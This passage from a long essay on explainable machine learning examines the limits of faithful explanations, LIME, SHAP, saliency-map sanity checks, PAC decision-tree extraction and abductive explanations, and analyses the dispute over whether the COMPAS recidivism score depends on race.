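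For real text, nobody knows how much is left after subtracting the entropy. The remainder can't be much more than the length of a complete description of the true probabilities, because those probabilities could be used as Q. So the impossibility result matters only if no short program could produce text with the right probabilities. Suzuki and Wang suspect that none could, because text generation worked badly before large language models, but they call this a hypothesis that numerical computation cannot confirm.

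The inequality is uninformative for a single loan decision. C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y, and "approve" or "deny" takes one bit, which is too small to matter next to the constant. The result concerns long outputs such as texts and images and has little to do with the credit and bail models that prompted Rudin's article.

Suzuki and Wang draw a very different conclusion from Rudin's. They think that developers usually can't change the environment and won't sacrifice performance or readability, so they should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Rudin would give up the black box instead. The inequality is compatible with both positions, since it only rules out having all four things at once. Suzuki and Wang mention something like her option as an exception, saying that a simpler model's explanation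 may be completely faithful where people can accept worse performance. Rudin disputes that simpler models usually perform worse on tabular data, and only experiments can settle that.

Giving up complete faithfulness is also a smaller concession than it seems, because an explanation can be true without being completely faithful. For example, "C alone is enough for denial" is true, though it is not completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition. They blur this difference when they recommend that institutions plan for explanations that "continue to be unfaithful". Their theorem shows only that explanations will be incomplete or long.

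### Short is not the same as understandable

Both results use length as a stand-in for what people can understand. Suzuki and Wang assume only that people can't understand a text too long to read. At 238 words a minute, someone who never slept could read about 4 billion bits a year. The weight file of a language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, is a completely faithful explanation of the model, but it would take that person seven years to read, so it is no use to anyone as an explanation.

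But the size of the file gives only an upper limit on the model's Kolmogorov complexity, so it doesn't show whether a much shorter program would behave the same way. For example, if a network with a million parameters learned the ten-of-twenty rule perfectly, a one-line program would describe its behaviour.

A short program can also be incomprehensible. Suppose a bank scrambled each application with a cryptographic hash function and refused the loan if the result was odd. The code might fit on two pages, and an applicant could follow every line without knowing what sort of person gets refused. Short programs can also take an extremely long time to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as something their theorem does not account for.

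Some long texts are also easy to use. Suzuki and Wang argue that if a long explanation is readable because it is repetitive, it must have a short version. That argument doesn't cover a telephone directory, which has no short version, but anyone can look up a number in it without reading it all. A refused client can use Rudin's lending model with hundreds of clauses in the same way.

### Trees with a proven rate of agreement

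The theorems so far show that short explanations of complex models must contain errors. Sometimes it is also possible to prove that the errors are rare, which is more useful to users. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues fit a decision tree to a black box's classifications of random inputs. They then use "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory to bound how often the tree and the black box disagree.

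In the simplest case, the tree matches the black box on all m inputs in the sample. A tree is bad if it disagrees with the black box on more than a share ε of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Any given bad tree matches the whole sample with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are N possible trees, the probability that at least one bad tree does so is at most N(1 − ε)ᵐ, which shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample of a few hundred can be enough even if there are billions of inputs. Ozaki and colleagues extend the method to trees that make up to k errors on the sample. They assume that one of the candidate trees matches the black box exactly, but the calculation doesn't depend on this, so it also works for black boxes that no small tree matches exactly.

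They tried it on gender bias in four language models that predict a missing word in a sentence, two versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa. Each sentence had the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", with five periods of birth, nine locations and eight occupations. That makes 22 yes-or-no features and 360 possible sentences. The tree had to predict whether the model would fill the blank with "she" or "he".

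Ozaki and colleagues aimed for at least 80% agreement with 90% confidence. By their formula, this takes between 124 and 546 sentences, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors allowed. For a tree with three questions and at most ten errors, it takes 277, the setting they used to extract a tree from RoBERTa-base. One step in their proof for trees with errors is invalid, but the guarantee still holds in this case. Even with their generous count of 31 billion candidate trees, the probability that at least one tree with less than 80% agreement makes ten or fewer errors on 277 sentences is below one in 4,000.

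Occupation mattered most for the choice of pronoun. The rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the common rules in the extracted trees, followed by rules that an industrialist, a footballer or a boxer is "he". Trees needed more questions to make fewer errors, with at least ten needed to make no more than five errors on the sample and eighteen to make none.

The experiment was small enough that Ozaki and colleagues could have done without the theory. Six of their sixteen sample sizes are larger than 360, so in those cases they could have tested every sentence and measured the agreement exactly. A guarantee of 80% is also weak, since it allows twice the 10% error rate that Rudin considers untrustworthy. Raising it to 99% would take only about 2,650 random inputs for a tree with three questions, but the tree would have to match the black box on every one of them, and a tree that small often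 won't.

The guarantee covers only output agreement, and only for inputs from the same source as the sample. A sample from the bank's files would give the misleading penalty-rate surrogate a perfect score, but an auditor who can query the model can choose a better source. Ozaki and colleagues' template combines every occupation with every location and period of birth, so a rule about nurses that holds across all the combinations can't depend on their being born in Europe or in the 1950s.

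## How often do LIME, SHAP and saliency maps misdescribe a model?

An analyst can count how often a surrogate disagrees with the model, but feature attributions have no comparable error rate. Researchers therefore test them in other ways, such as checking whether the scores change when the model does.

An attribution can be wrong, as when it credits a feature the model ignores. It can also be correct but mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to a different question. A more careful calculation wouldn't fix the second problem.

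### LIME

To explain one prediction, LIME makes copies of the input with some features switched off, for example by deleting words from a text. It runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model to the outputs by minimising the squared error, weighting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model's coefficients are the features' importance scores.

Suppose the bank drops missed payments from its rule and denies a loan only if the applicant has both a short credit history (A) and a past default (B). For an applicant with both, LIME can test four versions of her application, with A and B each on or off. A denial counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and a version's weight halves with each feature switched off.

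| Version | Weight | Model | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0 | −0.44 |

The best fit is −0.44 + 0.67A + 0.67B, so each feature scores 0.67. The scores correctly reflect that both features push towards denial and that the rule treats them alike, but a linear model can't express that they count only in combination. In this one, fixing the second problem after the first helps her just as much again, when fixing either one is enough to get her the loan.

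Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju write in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't hold back any of the altered copies of an input to test the fit. They worry that with few copies, the scores may partly reflect which ones the software happened to draw.

### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when those features have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a reference population. With d features, the score of feature j is

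φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when j becomes known. The first is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

Take the same applicant, and suppose that half of the reference population have a short history and a fifth have a past default, independently of each other. A tenth have both, so v(∅) = 0.1. If only her short history is known, the chance of denial is 0.2. If only her default is known, it is 0.5, and with both it is 1. With two features, both weights are ½:

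- φ_A = ½(0.2 − 0.1) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.3
- φ_B = ½(0.5 − 0.1) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.6

The scores add up to 0.9, the gap between her output and the average. The rule treats the two facts the same way, but the default scores twice as much as the short history because defaults are rarer. The scores correctly describe how each fact sets her apart from the average applicant, but she would be wrong to conclude that clearing the default would help her more than a longer history would. At a branch where half the applicants have defaulted, the same model would give the same applicant scores of 0.375 for both facts.

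The number of sets doubles with each feature, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample, which adds some ordinary sampling error.

### Saliency maps

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. A gradient saliency map shows the derivative of one label's score with respect to each pixel, with larger derivatives displayed as brighter points. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The map leaves out the effect of larger changes and interactions between pixels. A derivative can also be close to zero because the score has levelled off, even if the pixel matters. Integrated Gradients, a variant, is meant to correct for this levelling off. It averages the derivatives along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real picture, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's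 values in the two images.

Rudin uses the picture with near-identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" to illustrate what such maps omit. Both maps might be correct, since a network can use the same region of an image to score both labels. The maps show which region the network uses, but not how it uses it. Rudin also objects to the habit of publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then never see that the map for a wrong label may look just as convincing. The maps could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

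One picture can't show how common this is. It also can't show whether the network uses the same pixels for both labels or the mapping method produces maps that barely depend on the network.

### Maps of networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones, block by block from the output end, until no trained weights remained. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, stayed the same throughout, as did maps from Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test because their maps changed.

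In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped correlating with the original map almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible even if the gradients are noise.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned its shape. The researchers point out that an edge detector, which involves no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

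A saliency map that stays the same when the model's training is erased can't describe what the model learned, so this is an error. But the result applies only to particular saliency methods. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the test itself. A network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers, so some resemblance to the original map is expected partway through the test. A map that doesn't change even when every layer is random is harder to excuse.

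### When methods disagree

In the loan example, LIME scored the two features equally and SHAP scored one twice as high as the other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) investigates how common such conflicts are. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 21 had encountered them. The paper also compares six explanation methods on tables, news text and photographs. One of the models was a neural network trained on seven features from the records of 4,937 defendants. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants.

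The methods agreed more on which features made the top five, but this means little because there were only seven features, and two random top-five lists would share more than three on average. In the news text, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of an image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

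Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box, but differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they use and in how they measure the error. Two linear models fitted to different neighbourhoods of a curved function will have different slopes, and each may be the best fit for its own neighbourhood.

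Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that a linear model can achieve. Any linear explanation must then be wrong by at least D for some input, so it does badly in any neighbourhood that contains that input, however accurate it is elsewhere. This resembles the earlier result that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere, but it concerns local explanations. If the black box is linear, D is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error. The theorem also isn't an objection to an explanation that comes with a stated neighbourhood. Han and colleagues conclude that users should choose the neighbourhood before the method.

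When explanations conflict, people often choose between them without measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred a method because its paper was more recent or had better theory, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Only 14 said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured fidelity. The paper's figure of 86% for responses that showed arbitrary heuristics or no solution is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

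Even experts are poor at judging by intuition whether an explanation is faithful. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave 22 doctors and 22 computer science students invented saliency maps, each with a faithfulness score that was either very high or very low. Doctors who could read the chest x-rays trusted a model if the map highlighted the medically relevant part of the lung, largely regardless of the score. People who judge explanations this way can also be deceived, since an organisation can make attributions misleading on purpose.

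*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong, or users can misread both.

### No better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, these predictions can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method with two properties, which the paper calls completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its function would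 get alone.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, an applicant's debts, and gives her a 0.5 risk of default. Completeness requires the score for her debts to equal 0.5 minus the average risk. If the average is also 0.5, the score is zero, whether more debt would raise her risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. We can raise the score to 0.3 without changing how the model behaves near her, by changing its predictions for very different applicants until the average is 0.2. So for any two ways a model might behave near her, there are two models that behave in those ways and give her debts the same score, and no test based on that score can tell them apart.

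The theorem applies only when the feature is continuous, or at least takes more than a few values, and the reference population includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain the counterexamples, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a short rule on yes-or-no features. It also describes the worst case, which might not occur in trained networks.

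Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on real models, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Using twenty test examples, they changed features by up to 10% of their range and compared the model's response with the response expected from each method's feature scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance in almost every experiment. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

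SHAP scores are meant to divide up a prediction among the features, but people also use them to forecast what the model will do when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of patient survival. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the values were calculated perfectly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. This takes little computation for one feature, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

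Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if the functions compatible with it are, as a group, less able to fit random noise than those compatible with the prediction alone. By this standard, a gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function might have the reported slope at one point and turn sharply just beside it. SHAP isn't informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow tree or a function that bends only gently. Günther and colleagues also suggest guaranteeing that an explanation holds for all inputs near the one being explained. Without such a guarantee, an applicant can learn very little from a correct gradient about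 what to change.

When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a ranking that stays the same whenever the bank retrains must therefore be wrong about some of the models or decline to order the two features. The core proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer. The result doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one particular model, but it undermines any claim to have found the most important features in general.

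### Finding unknown faults

LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers because the headers were part of the message it explained. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when users don't know what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on x-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

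They then compared gradient-based maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.47 and 0.88, while networks that didn't scored between 0.41 and 0.81. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the networks that didn't rely on the tag scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. The tag may have influenced them slightly, but maps that mark it this strongly wrongly suggest that they relied on it.

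Even a perfect attribution map can't reveal that the network relies on tags if the image has no tag to highlight. Such a map is correct for that image, but users may mistake it for evidence that the network doesn't rely on tags.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For networks with a hidden fault, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned about possible faults and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may reveal unknown faults, and proposes a score for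 comparing how well all types of explanation do this.

Adebayo and colleagues established which networks relied on the tag by adding it to images and counting how many predictions changed, which didn't require explanations. Anyone who suspects a particular fault and can run the model can do the same.

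## Why do accounts of the COMPAS recidivism score contradict each other?

Outsiders who tried to explain COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use, couldn't test it by changing its inputs. They worked from scores that one Florida county released, matched to court records, and reached incompatible conclusions about whether the score depends on race.

The company equivant, formerly Northpointe, owns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The software rates a defendant's risk of committing any new crime (the general score) and of committing a violent one (the violent score) from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. *Layered Opacity* (2022) quotes *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, as saying that the company considers COMPAS a trade secret. At least one jail still uses the tool. In 2026,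 the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examined it in a New Mexico jail, where the concern is misconduct in custody.

### An equation without its numbers

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the form of the violent score:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

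The last three terms are subscales, which the software computes from groups of answers to a questionnaire. The guide lists the answers that belong to each subscale but omits their weights and the method for combining them. The general score has the same form, with subscales for criminal involvement and substance abuse in place of violence and noncompliance. Neither formula has a term for race. The result can be any number, and the software turns it into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population.

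Accounts of COMPAS disagree even about how many inputs it has. The questionnaire has 137 items, and critics have often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to a 2018 article, calls this highly misleading, because most items record what help a person needs and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The guide's equation has five inputs. Each subscale combines several answers, and up to 26 of the 137 items go into the violent score.

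### ProPublica's race coefficients

In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a logistic regression on 6,172 of them, all scored before trial. The regression estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a medium or high score when the other features stay the same. The features were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45 or over 45), number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

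The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477 for the general score and, in a smaller sample, 0.659 for the violent score. ProPublica translated these into a 45% and a 77% higher likelihood of a medium or high score than for comparable white defendants. But those percentages apply only to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences. According to the regression, a white man in this group has an 18% chance of a medium or high general score, and a Black man has a 26% chance. If both instead had ten prior offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, so the Black man would be only 10% more likely to get such a score.

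ProPublica's news story says the test "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, recidivism, age and gender. But the test did not control for anything ProPublica had no data on, including all twelve answers behind the vocation and education subscale. One of the twelve questions asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage compared to others. If Black defendants more often answer that it is hard, and the answer adds points, the race coefficient will be positive even though the formula has no race term. The coefficient can therefore correctly describe who gets high scores while misrepresenting how the software computes them.

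ProPublica also compared the score's errors by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

### The criminologists' rejoinder

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) reanalysed the same data and found no racial bias. They object that the recidivism scales were developed for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scores on defendants awaiting trial, so errors in that group had consequences. They also find it odd to predict a score from an arrest made after the score was computed. This is a fair objection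 to treating the regression as an account of how COMPAS works, since a later arrest can't be an input.

Their main complaint is that ProPublica tested for the wrong thing. By the standards of educational and psychological testing, a score is unbiased if it corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. COMPAS roughly meets that standard for general recidivism. A randomly chosen defendant who was later rearrested has a higher score than one who wasn't about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants. Adding race to a model of rearrest that already includes the COMPAS score makes no significant difference.

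The tables Flores and colleagues publish nevertheless contain nearly the same gap in error rates that ProPublica reported:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, of those with a low score | 29% | 35% |
| Rearrested, of those with a medium score | 53% | 56% |
| Rearrested, of those with a high score | 73% | 75% |
| Medium or high score, of those not rearrested | 22% | 42% |
| Low score, of those rearrested | 50% | 28% |

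If only a high score counts as a prediction of rearrest, the share of people wrongly rated as risky falls to 5% among white defendants and 14% among Black defendants. This narrows the gap in percentage points but increases the ratio between the two rates.

Both sets of figures can be right because the groups have different rates of rearrest, 39% for white and 52% for Black defendants. A high score can mean the same chance of rearrest in both groups, yet be given to a larger share of the people in one group who are not rearrested. Suppose a score has two levels, and in both groups police rearrest 60% of people with a high score and 30% of people with a low one. In the first group, 50 out of 100 people have a high score. Twenty of them are not rearrested, along with 35 of those with a low score, so 20 of the 55 people who are not rearrested had a high score, or 36%. In the second group, only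 20 out of 100 people have a high score. Eight of them are not rearrested, along with 56 of those with a low score, so the figure is 8 out of 64, or 12.5%.

The score in this example could be computed from anything, so unequal error rates don't show that a formula uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found that a model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Flores and colleagues tested what a score predicts, so their results give very little evidence about what goes into it.

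### The lower edge of the plot

Other researchers tried to recover the formula itself. In 2018, the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin fitted linear models to the violent recidivism score. According to *Breaking open the "black box"* (Prison Policy Initiative, 2018), Stevenson and Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the score to age, with average scores falling sharply between ages 18 and 30. Also in 2018, Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the effect of age doesn't have to follow a straight line.

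Rudin and colleagues think the additive form is probably right but reject both analyses because they relied on only ProPublica's features. If young defendants also tend to give riskier answers to the questions missing from that data, a model fitted without those answers will include their effect in its estimate of the effect of age, even with a better choice of curve.

Their own method is meant to work without the missing answers. They assume that the raw score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, and that no subscale can lower it. The lowest raw score among people aged 30 should then belong to someone with no criminal history before the current arrest and the least risky answer to every question. That person's subscale terms are all zero, which leaves only the contribution of age. The lowest scores at each age form the lower edge of a plot of score against age. The missing answers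 can raise people's scores above this edge but can't move it. A computer program calculates the scores, so there is no random noise apart from data errors.

The edge bends in the Broward data, though it would be a straight line if the guide's equation were literally correct. For each score, Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong, then fitted a linear spline, a line made of connected straight pieces, to about a hundred defendants with no known criminal history. On the fitted line, the general score falls by about 0.056 points per year of age before 33, 0.033 between 33 and 50, and 0.021 after 50. The line for the violent score bends much more, falling by 0.2 points a year up to age 22 but by less than 0.03 a year after 48.

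For most ages, the method needs at least one defendant who has the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not at all for the 22 answers about work, education and drugs. If hardly any 18-year-old in the county had a steady job, even the lowest score at 18 would include some points for vocation, and the edge would be steeper at young ages even if the software's formula were linear in age. Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption plausible because most inputs have only a few possible values and the least risky answers are fairly common, but they concede that a formula linear in age could produce a bend when applied to real defendants.

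Everyone on the edge also had their first arrest at their current age, so the edge can show only the combined effect of the two age variables, not how much each contributes.

### From a curve to a race effect

A model that assumes the wrong relationship between age and the score can give race a nonzero coefficient even when the score doesn't depend on race. Suppose a score depends only on age and follows the fitted curve for the general score, which gives −1.30 at age 20, −2.28 at 40 and −2.79 at 60. Half of one group are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in another group is 40. An analyst fits a straight line for age plus a coefficient for group. A straight line from the 20-year-olds to the 60-year-olds passes through −2.05 at age 40, but the 40-year-olds score −2.28. To fit everyone, the model has to add 0.23 points for membership in the first group.

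An age difference between groups doesn't always produce this effect. If half of one group is aged 20 and half 40, and half of another group of the same size is aged 40 and half 60, the same model gives a group coefficient of exactly zero. So the curve alone doesn't prove that ProPublica's coefficient is an artefact.

ProPublica used three age brackets, so it didn't fit a straight line either. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrote in their preprint that it had "assumed linearity in age", but corrected this in the published version. Brackets cause a similar problem because the model treats everyone in a bracket as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, the violent score falls by 0.92 points between ages 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.09 points between 25 and 45. If the Black defendants under 25 were younger on average than the white defendants under 25, the race coefficient would have included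 some of the effect of age.

To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each defendant's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. They did not refit ProPublica's regression with the curved age term, which would have been another way to test it. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562. The improvement was similar for three other, more flexible kinds of model, and for all four kinds on the violent score. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all.

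However, a small improvement in accuracy can hide a sizeable difference between groups. If race entered the linear model as a single yes-or-no feature, an improvement of this size implies a gap of at least about 0.22 points between the groups. For a defendant under 33, that equals the effect of about four years of age. The gap may well come from the missing answers about work and drugs, which Rudin and colleagues expect to correlate with race. Their more cautious statement, that COMPAS does not *necessarily* depend on race except through age and criminal history, is easier to defend than "at most weak dependence".

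### equivant's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied on behalf of equivant. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote parts of the reply and answer it in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza say that the guide contains a "clearly informal description" of the violent score, and that transformations of variables are beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answer that the description is an equation. They suspect that, as their curve implies, the real formula uses some function of age where the guide uses age itself. In the quoted passages, Jackson and Mendoza don't say what the transformation is, or even that there is one, but their reply removes the main reason for thinking that the formula is linear in age.

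Jackson and Mendoza also found weaknesses in the reconstruction. Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age to show that nothing depending on age was left after they subtracted the curve, but both versions included age at first arrest. A model can use that variable as a substitute for age, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Rudin and colleagues reply that they looked for an effect of age at first arrest and couldn't find one.

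The other correction affected their results. They had counted charges, but COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. After they recounted, the plot of the general score against criminal history had a clearer lower edge. Their original article had found that the score depended surprisingly weakly on criminal history, and they now think cleaner data might make it possible to recover this dependence. So at least part of the original finding may have come from using the wrong input, and only the company was in a position to notice the mistake.

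According to the reply, every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. Defendants don't have that access, and in Wisconsin, a court report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues add that equivant was trying to make the model public under a patent, which they welcome as a big change.

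### "Because they are black"

The explanation in Rudin's race example, "predicted to be arrested because they are black", could closely match the outputs of a model that never uses race. Suppose a model flags everyone with at least three prior arrests and considers nothing else. In a hypothetical county, 450 of 500 Black defendants and 50 of 500 white defendants have that many. The rule "flag Black defendants" would then agree with the model on 900 of the 1,000 defendants, or 90%, but it would not be faithful to the model's computation, which uses only prior arrests.

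In Broward County, race alone is a much worse guide to the score. ProPublica's counts imply that the rule "medium or high if Black, low if white" matches COMPAS for 61% of Black and white defendants, compared with 51% for a rule that calls everyone low. Models that combine race with age and prior offences are more likely to mislead than this rule, because they fit well. Rudin and colleagues confirmed that such a model predicts COMPAS scores well, but whenever they used race to model the remainder of the score, they found a model without race that was almost as accurate. Nobody can tell from the released data alone which of these models resembles the COMPAS formula.

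### Secret or complicated?

Rudin, Wang and Coker's account is also a post-hoc explanation. They write that only the designers of COMPAS know the true formula, so their hypotheses "cannot be verified". Their article could therefore be another convincing explanation that misdescribes the model. But if they are right about age, outsiders recovered part of a black box from its outputs, which complicates the broader case against post-hoc explanations.

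The case is also weak evidence about complicated models. According to Rudin and colleagues, equivant described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features, so only secrecy makes it a black box. Someone with permission to run the software could enter the same answers for an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old and see the effect of age, without any assumptions about the lower edge of a plot. Researchers can often run the same kind of test on a neural network, but the effect of changing an input may differ from person to person. Jackson and Mendoza accuse Rudin and colleagues of conflating complexity with secrecy. The criticism is fair when someone cites COMPAS as evidence that complicated models can't be explained.

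The COMPAS case is much stronger as an argument against secrecy. People spent years disputing the shape of an age term that the company could have published in one line, and simple public rules seem to predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, warns in a commentary excerpted in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms* that findings about one tool in one county don't necessarily extend to other risk assessments, many of which are neither secret nor particularly complex.

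Publishing the formula would show whether any item stands in for race and how many points it adds, but not whether the score is fair. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova replies that a simple public formula is not enough, since scores inform decisions about defendants but don't make them. She also points to studies of a health-insurance algorithm and of face-analysis software in which very simple statistics exposed unfairness. Rudin and colleagues answer that bias is often much easier to detect in an interpretable model, and doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. But ProPublica calculated its error rates from scores and later arrests, so publishing the formula wouldn't have changed them.

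## Can an explanation of one prediction be logically guaranteed?

An abductive explanation is guaranteed to be true of the model, unlike what LIME, SHAP and saliency maps report about a prediction. It is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, as in "C alone is enough for denial". Shih, Choi and Darwiche worked out how to compute such sets for classifiers that estimate the probability of an outcome (*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, 2018). Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva extended the idea to any model that a program can translate into logical constraints (*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, 2018).

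Let v be the applicant's feature values and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the prediction f(v) if

for every possible input x: if x has the same values as v on all features in S, then f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. The loan model, which denies if (A and B) or C, gives these:

| Applicant | Model | Abductive explanations |
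|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all true | deny | {C} and {A, B} |
| only A and B true | deny | {A, B} |
| only C true | deny | {C} |
| none true | approve | {A, C} and {B, C} |

In the second row, the loan is denied whether or not C is true, so the explanation doesn't need C. If either A or B were removed from the set, some applicant with the same remaining values would get the loan. In the last row, an applicant without problems A and C is guaranteed approval, because B alone doesn't lead to denial.

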